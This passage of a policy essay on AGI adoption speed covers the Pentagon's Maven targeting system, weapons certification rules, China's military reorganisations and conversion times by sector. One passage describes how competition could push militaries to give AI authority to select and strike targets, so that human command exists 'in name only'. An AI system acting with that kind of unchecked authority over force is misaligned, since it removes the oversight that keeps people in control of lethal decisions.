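None of this is good evidence about AGI, because the surveys measure the use of systems that people still have to supervise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the data fit either slow integration or the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend money on reorganising first and see the benefit later. The surveys also cover only organisations that already exist. If an AI-run newcomer drove half of them out of business, the failed companies would not answer next year's survey, and the newcomer might have almost no staff to answer it. Surveys can therefore show how fast existing organisations are reforming but will tend to miss new organisations that bypass them.

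### How the US armed forces use Maven

An army is among the hardest organisations to bypass, because governments do not let newcomers compete with it. The American armed forces have instead added AI to their existing operations. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using software. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. The main product is now the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. The system combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map.

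In a typical case, the software marks a shape as a probable missile launcher. An analyst compares it with other images, and an officer nominates it as a target. The system can then suggest which available weapons could reach it. A commander with the legal authority decides whether to strike, often with advice from a military lawyer. Developers can add a language model to summarise intelligence reports or draft plans, but the model becomes part of a process that soldiers already know.

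The savings in staff can be very large. In a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that about 20 people using the Maven software could match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a real war, so it may overstate the saving. Even if the hundredfold figure is accurate, the corps still had its commander, troops and artillery, and it needed several years of repeated exercises to reach that efficiency.

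Before a better model can join this system, security officials have to authorise it for classified networks, and testers have to check that it works with military data and sensors. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If machine learning changed how such a weapon behaved, the armed forces had to test it again. People who expect fast change predict that an AGI would keep learning on the job, which would repeatedly trigger that requirement. But the directive applied to weapons, so it put fewer limits on software that only gives advice.

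In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make new models available within 30 days of their public release, instead of the year or more that certification can take. If the armed forces met this target, a seven-month American lead would give them about six months with a model that China could not match, though officers would need part of that time to learn when the model was wrong.

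The Cipher Brief article argues that armed forces need a model that is certified, tested and integrated into their systems, but that it doesn't have to be the newest. This is persuasive for finding vehicles in satellite images, where a reliable older model may be enough, but less so for hacking, where, as Furman points out, the second-best model may not work.

AGI would put the most pressure on military command. If an enemy's AI could choose and attack targets in seconds, a force that waited for a commander's approval might lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to push countries into giving AI more power. A commander might then approve hundreds of strikes without time to examine any of them, so the army's chain of command would exist in name only.

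Governments can also bypass existing branches of their armed forces by creating new ones. In 2024 Ukraine set up a branch for drones and other unmanned systems, separate from its army, navy and air force. A new branch can write its own training and buying rules from the start, though it still needs people, money and the cooperation of the older branches.

### How China's armed forces compare

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and a commander usually shares authority with a political commissar. In 2015 Beijing created the Strategic Support Force to handle space, cyber and electronic warfare, and in 2024 it abolished that force and divided its work among three new ones. Beijing can evidently reorganise its forces quickly by order, but doing so again after less than nine years suggests that the first design did not work well.

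Corruption may also have slowed China's purchases of new military equipment. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled the former defence minister Li Shangfu for bribery. He had earlier run the department that buys weapons. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had less chance than American ones to learn how new systems perform in combat.

China reviews models before their public release, and the Cipher Brief article claims that this speeds up deployment. Chinese forces would still have to test a model for military use, because the review concerns what the model may say to the public. Passing it does not show that the model can interpret a radar signal or work on a damaged network.

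China's party leaders might like an AI that obeys them and, unlike a general, does not build a following of its own. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the reasons for any government to automate its administration. But the same leaders might hesitate to let distant commanders use a system that Beijing could not supervise. Public evidence does not show whether American or Chinese forces would put AGI to use faster.

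### What this means for conversion time

If new organisations can do the work, a country's conversion time depends on whichever is faster, building them or reforming the old ones. Where law or property keeps new organisations out, the country can only reform the old ones.

| Work | Whether a newcomer can bypass the old organisation | What mostly determines conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, software, routine legal work | Usually | Computing power and finding customers |
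| Banking and insurance | Yes, with capital and a licence | The regulator |
| Railways, ports and power supply | Rarely | Construction and permission to use land |
| Taxation and courts | No | Legislation and public acceptance |
| National defence | Only if the government creates a new force | Testing, procurement and training |

An AGI could therefore transform a country's translation business within months and leave its courts almost unchanged for years. Governments have considerable control over how quickly each sector changes. Suppose existing insurers need ten years to reorganise around AGI, while AI-run newcomers need six years after getting a licence to win most of the market. If licensing takes two years, the industry's conversion to AGI would take eight. Issuing the licence in three months would cut that by 21 months, three times the American lead in AI, but would give the government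 much less time to check whether any person was still in charge of the insurer.
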